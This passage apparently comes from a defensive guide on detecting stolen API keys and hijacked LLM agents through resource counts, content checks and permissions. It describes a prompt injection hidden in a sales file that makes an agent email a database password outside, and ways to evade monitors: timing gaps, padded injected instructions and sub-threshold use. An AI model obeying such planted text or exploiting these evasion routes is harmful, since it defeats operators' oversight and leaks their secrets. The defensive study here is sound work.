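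To test the monitor, someone outside the security team can use a decoy key once, from an unfamiliar network, without warning the person on call. The incident lead should know about the test, so that nobody shuts down a real service in response.

The decoy's permissions determine which alarms it can test. Elastic's rule for a key that lists Bedrock models and then calls one requires both requests to succeed, so a decoy with no permissions can't trigger it. Detecting refused requests requires a separate rule, such as Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Unauthorized Foundation Model Access Attempt*, which covers failed attempts to gain access to models. The tester can also check the first rule's 15-minute limit by waiting 16 minutes between the two requests. The rule shouldn't trigger after that delay, so a thief could avoid it by waiting just as long.

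### What to measure

Detection delay should run until a person reads the alert, since an unread alert hasn't helped anyone. Loss before containment is everything spent up to the last call the provider accepts. The company should repeat each test at different hours and record the worst result as well as the median, because the worst will probably come from a weekend night.

A few successful tests are weak evidence that a monitor is reliable. If it catches ten test attacks out of ten, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74%, at 95% confidence.

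The third measure is alarms per analyst per day. If two analysts share 12 alarms a day and each alarm takes 20 minutes, each analyst spends two hours a day on them. To estimate this number fairly, the test needs harmless sessions that are difficult to classify, such as nightly jobs and very long documents. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026) found in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* that one detector wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. They also recommend fixing thresholds before looking at the test data.

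*Optimal Thresholds for Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection in Dynamical Environments* (2016) chooses thresholds by weighing the cost of false alarms against the damage an attack does before detection. For example, suppose a false alarm takes $10 of an analyst's time:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per month | 150 | 30 |
| Cost of false alarms per month | $1,500 | $300 |
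| Loss in one theft | $500 | $5,000 |
| Total per month with one theft every two years | $1,521 | $508 |

The low threshold is cheaper only if thefts happen more often than about once every four months. A company that can't estimate how often thefts occur can still calculate this break-even rate and judge whether thefts could plausibly be that frequent.

### How well counts identify hijacked agents

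Many attacks on agents are meant to change what the agent does, not how much it consumes. Researchers often compare detectors for such attacks by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen attacked session as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

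Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, compared detectors that read the text of tool arguments and replies with detectors that read only metadata. The metadata was each tool's name, a short code calculated from its arguments, and the length of its reply. The main dataset had 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones, in which the attacker had altered what went into a tool, what came out, or both. An attacker might, for example, replace one file path with another. These changes were not meant to increase resource use.

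On tasks that were not in the training data, the detector scored 0.64 using metadata and between 0.89 and 0.975 using content. When Zavrak divided the sessions at random, the metadata score rose to 0.90. A random split puts sessions from the same task in both the training data and the test data. Because different tasks use different tools, the detector can then score well without learning anything about attacks. For example, if most of the training sessions with a calendar tool are attacks, it can flag every calendar session. A company that tests a detector on its own records should therefore keep some whole tasks out of the training data.

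Content detectors also miss attacks. In one test, a content detector caught 87% of the sessions in which the attacker changed both the inputs and the outputs, but only 37% of those in which only an input changed. All the attacked sessions came from one model, while the harmless ones came from eight, so the content detectors may have relied partly on that model's writing style.

The 0.64 applies only to Zavrak's metadata, which left out token totals, cost and timing, so other counts could still be useful. In Abbasi and colleagues' data, a detector that only counted calls to each tool scored 0.777 in the ordinary test and 0.788 on unseen tasks. The tasks in each subject area shared the same tools, so the detector couldn't rely on recognising the task. The attacks also differed from Zavrak's. An instruction planted in a tool's reply redirected the agent, which can change the tools it calls.

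Because of the base-rate problem, a detector with a good AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. One detector that combined tool counts with features such as session length had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of sessions were attacks, it would raise 203 alarms per 1,000 sessions, and only about 15 of them would be real attacks.

The same detector was also easy to fool. It had learned that hijacked sessions tended to have short tool replies. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each planted instruction, the share of attacks it caught fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't check whether the longer instructions would still have hijacked the agent. Detectors trained on this dataset did no better than chance on a second one, with scores from 0.47 to 0.52. The second dataset was the only one of these that clearly included denial-of-service attacks. They made up 101 of its 2,294 hijacked sessions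 and aimed to stop the agent from finishing its task.

### Better results on loops and other faults

Resource counts work much better when the problem is repetition. Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, used token counts, delays and the path of calls to find loops, errors and wrong paths in two systems of cooperating agents. Their best detector was 98% accurate on one system and 95% on the other. But they labelled a session as faulty if it called any agent or tool more than once, so a detector that only counted calls could reproduce many of the labels. The few faulty sessions their best detector missed were mostly short ones in which an agent took a wrong path without looping. The data included no attackers.

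An agent that gives up early may leave no sign in the resource counts. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied customer-service agents that stopped before finishing, with no error and no unusual delay. Using the number of steps to detect these failures gave an AUROC of 0.716 overall, but 0.769 on airline tasks and only 0.585 on retail tasks. Failing airline sessions tended to be longer than successful ones, while failing retail sessions were slightly shorter. An alarm for long sessions would therefore work for airline tasks but mislead operators on retail tasks.

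*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a detector that works while the agent is still running. Dubey trained it only on healthy runs, then measured how far each new step departed from them. It used timing, errors and output length, along with a numerical summary of the text, so it was not purely a resource monitor. Dubey introduced most of the failures on purpose.

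| Fault | Share detected, from the worst to the best of the datasets |
|---|---|
| Looping | 48% to 100% |
| A chain of tool errors | 17% to 100% |
| Badly formed data in a tool's reply | 5% to 50% |
| The wrong document in a tool's reply | 0% to 20% |

The low figures in the last two rows are for faults that change the data without changing what the agent does. Dubey also compared two models on the same long research task, with the same limit on false alarms. The detector caught 57% of failures with a Qwen model and 38% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Gemini runs gave the detector less time because they typically ended four steps after the fault began, compared with eight for Qwen.

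The detector performed badly on another model without retraining. After training on Qwen, it raised false alarms on 75% of healthy Llama runs and scored 0.527, close to guessing. Training on healthy Llama runs raised the score to 0.885. A company that switches models will probably need to reset its thresholds.

### One cheap, harmful action

Resource counts are most useful when the attacker wants the consumption itself or can't succeed without it. A thief who resells access has to run the model, and someone copying an archive has to retrieve its documents. Attacks with other aims can also raise consumption by accident. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026) describes tests of malicious skills in which some combinations of agent and model ran for a very long time or used an abnormal number of tokens. Defenders can't rely on such increases, because a harmful action may need no extra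 resources.

Suppose an agent at the shop reads a sales file every Friday and emails a report to a manager. A developer has left the database password in the agent's system prompt. An attacker hides an instruction in the sales file to add the password to the report and send it to an outside address. The session still has three model calls and two tool calls. The password adds about 30 output tokens, which cost roughly a tenth of a cent.

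| Record | What it contains | Would it raise an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Resource counts | The usual calls and about 30 extra tokens | No |
| Identity | The usual agent, key and user | No |
| Network | A connection to the shop's own mail server | No |
| Content | The password in the outgoing text | Yes, unless the agent encoded it first |
| Permissions | An attempt to email an address the agent may not contact | Yes, and the mail tool can refuse to send it |

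The permission record is the best second signal because it doesn't depend on recognising the password, and the refusal also prevents the theft. The shop gets this signal only if it has limited the addresses the agent can write to. If the agent had posted the password to the attacker's website instead, the network record would have shown a connection to an unfamiliar address.

A list of actions also isn't enough if the detector can't tell which of them are normal. In *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, Del Rosario (2025) trained a language model to classify OpenTelemetry traces and tested it on 15 harmless and 15 malicious traces. The attacks included stolen credentials, data theft and gradual increases in an agent's permissions. The model labelled ten of the harmless traces malicious, a false-positive rate of 66.7%, and the other five suspicious. It detected nine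 of the 15 attacks. It flagged a routine job that queried a database, made a PDF and emailed it, but rated a trace that sent a password file to an attacker's website as only suspicious.

With so few traces, the actual false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 85%. Del Rosario blames the training data, about 90% of which concerned attacks. Telling the model that most business workflows are harmless, and showing it examples, did not change the results. The model failed to interpret traces, which gives little evidence about alarms based on resource counts. But the result shows that a company needs plenty of ordinary sessions in its training data, even when it wants to find attacks.

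### Combining signals

The section on baselines recommended waiting for two signals before acting on a small rise in use. That rule would be a mistake for the emailed password, which would never produce a second signal. A refused email to an outside address should raise an alarm by itself, whatever the token count.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, combine two checks in this either-or way. The first asks whether an agent called its tools in a normal order, and the second asks whether the calls make sense for the task. One of their examples is a clinic's agent that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department. The order of calls is normal, so only the second check can catch the mistake. In tests on clinic and purchasing agents, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal behaviours for each, the system reached F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96. (F1 combines the share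 of abnormal cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct, and 1 is perfect.)

A language model can also compare each action with what the user asked for. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for this purpose, on their second dataset. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged 88% of hijacked sessions and 4% of harmless ones. It flagged 31% of harmless sessions on their first dataset. These checks cost money and require reading private text, so a company may prefer to run them only on sessions that send data out, delete something or change permissions.

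Some checks need no model or baseline. Dubey's simplest one recalculated the total in an agent's answer from the tool results the agent received. It caught 60% of failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the statistical detector caught 54% with 11 false alarms on the same runs. The check works only where the right answer follows from the data, as in a sales report.

### Attacks that stay below the threshold

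An attacker who knows about the alarms can try to avoid detection by using fewer resources. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) describes two ways to avoid detection when attacking industrial equipment. The attacker can keep the attack small enough to raise no alarms, or raise them only as often as false alarms normally occur. The second method would work against a team that only counts alarms, but is less likely to work if someone reads them, because the same API key would keep appearing.

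A thief who holds back earns much less. At $2 an hour, the thief in the Mexican Gemini case would have needed 4.7 years to spend what took two days. But a slow theft can still cost the victim more than a fast one that the monitor catches. If a company detects and stops a $1,715-an-hour thief in 35 minutes, it loses about $1,000. A thief who spends $2 an hour unnoticed costs the company the same amount after three weeks.

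*Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (2018) found the opposite in a simulation of road traffic. The detector caught larger attacks sooner, but they always did more total damage before detection, which made stealth "essentially pointless" in that example. This result depends on the detector eventually catching small attacks, so a company that wants the same protection needs alarms that add up small excesses over days or weeks.

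The victim's quiet hours limit a slow thief as well as a reseller. At Fable 5.2's prices, $2 buys about 190,000 tokens in the proportions of the refund question, enough to nearly triple the support key's use at 3 a.m. and set off the hourly alarm. If the thief avoids this by working only eight hours a day on weekdays, the theft brings in about $350 a month. That is too little for a resale business with one stolen key, but it could be enough if the business had a thousand keys from different companies. Each victim would lose little, and only the provider might be able to connect the cases.

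Copying half of the publisher's archive at five queries a day would similarly take between 400 days and more than five years. The publisher can still detect this by tracking how much of the archive the account has retrieved, as long as it doesn't reset the count every month. But an attacker who wants one password loses nothing by going slowly, because a single ordinary session is enough to get it.

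Raising a threshold to reduce false alarms lets a slow attacker use more without being detected. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) proposes changing the threshold at random from one period to the next. The shop could lower its small-rise thresholds for one randomly chosen week each month and accept more false alarms that week. A thief who had stayed just below the usual threshold would then exceed the lowered one, and couldn't predict when the change would happen.
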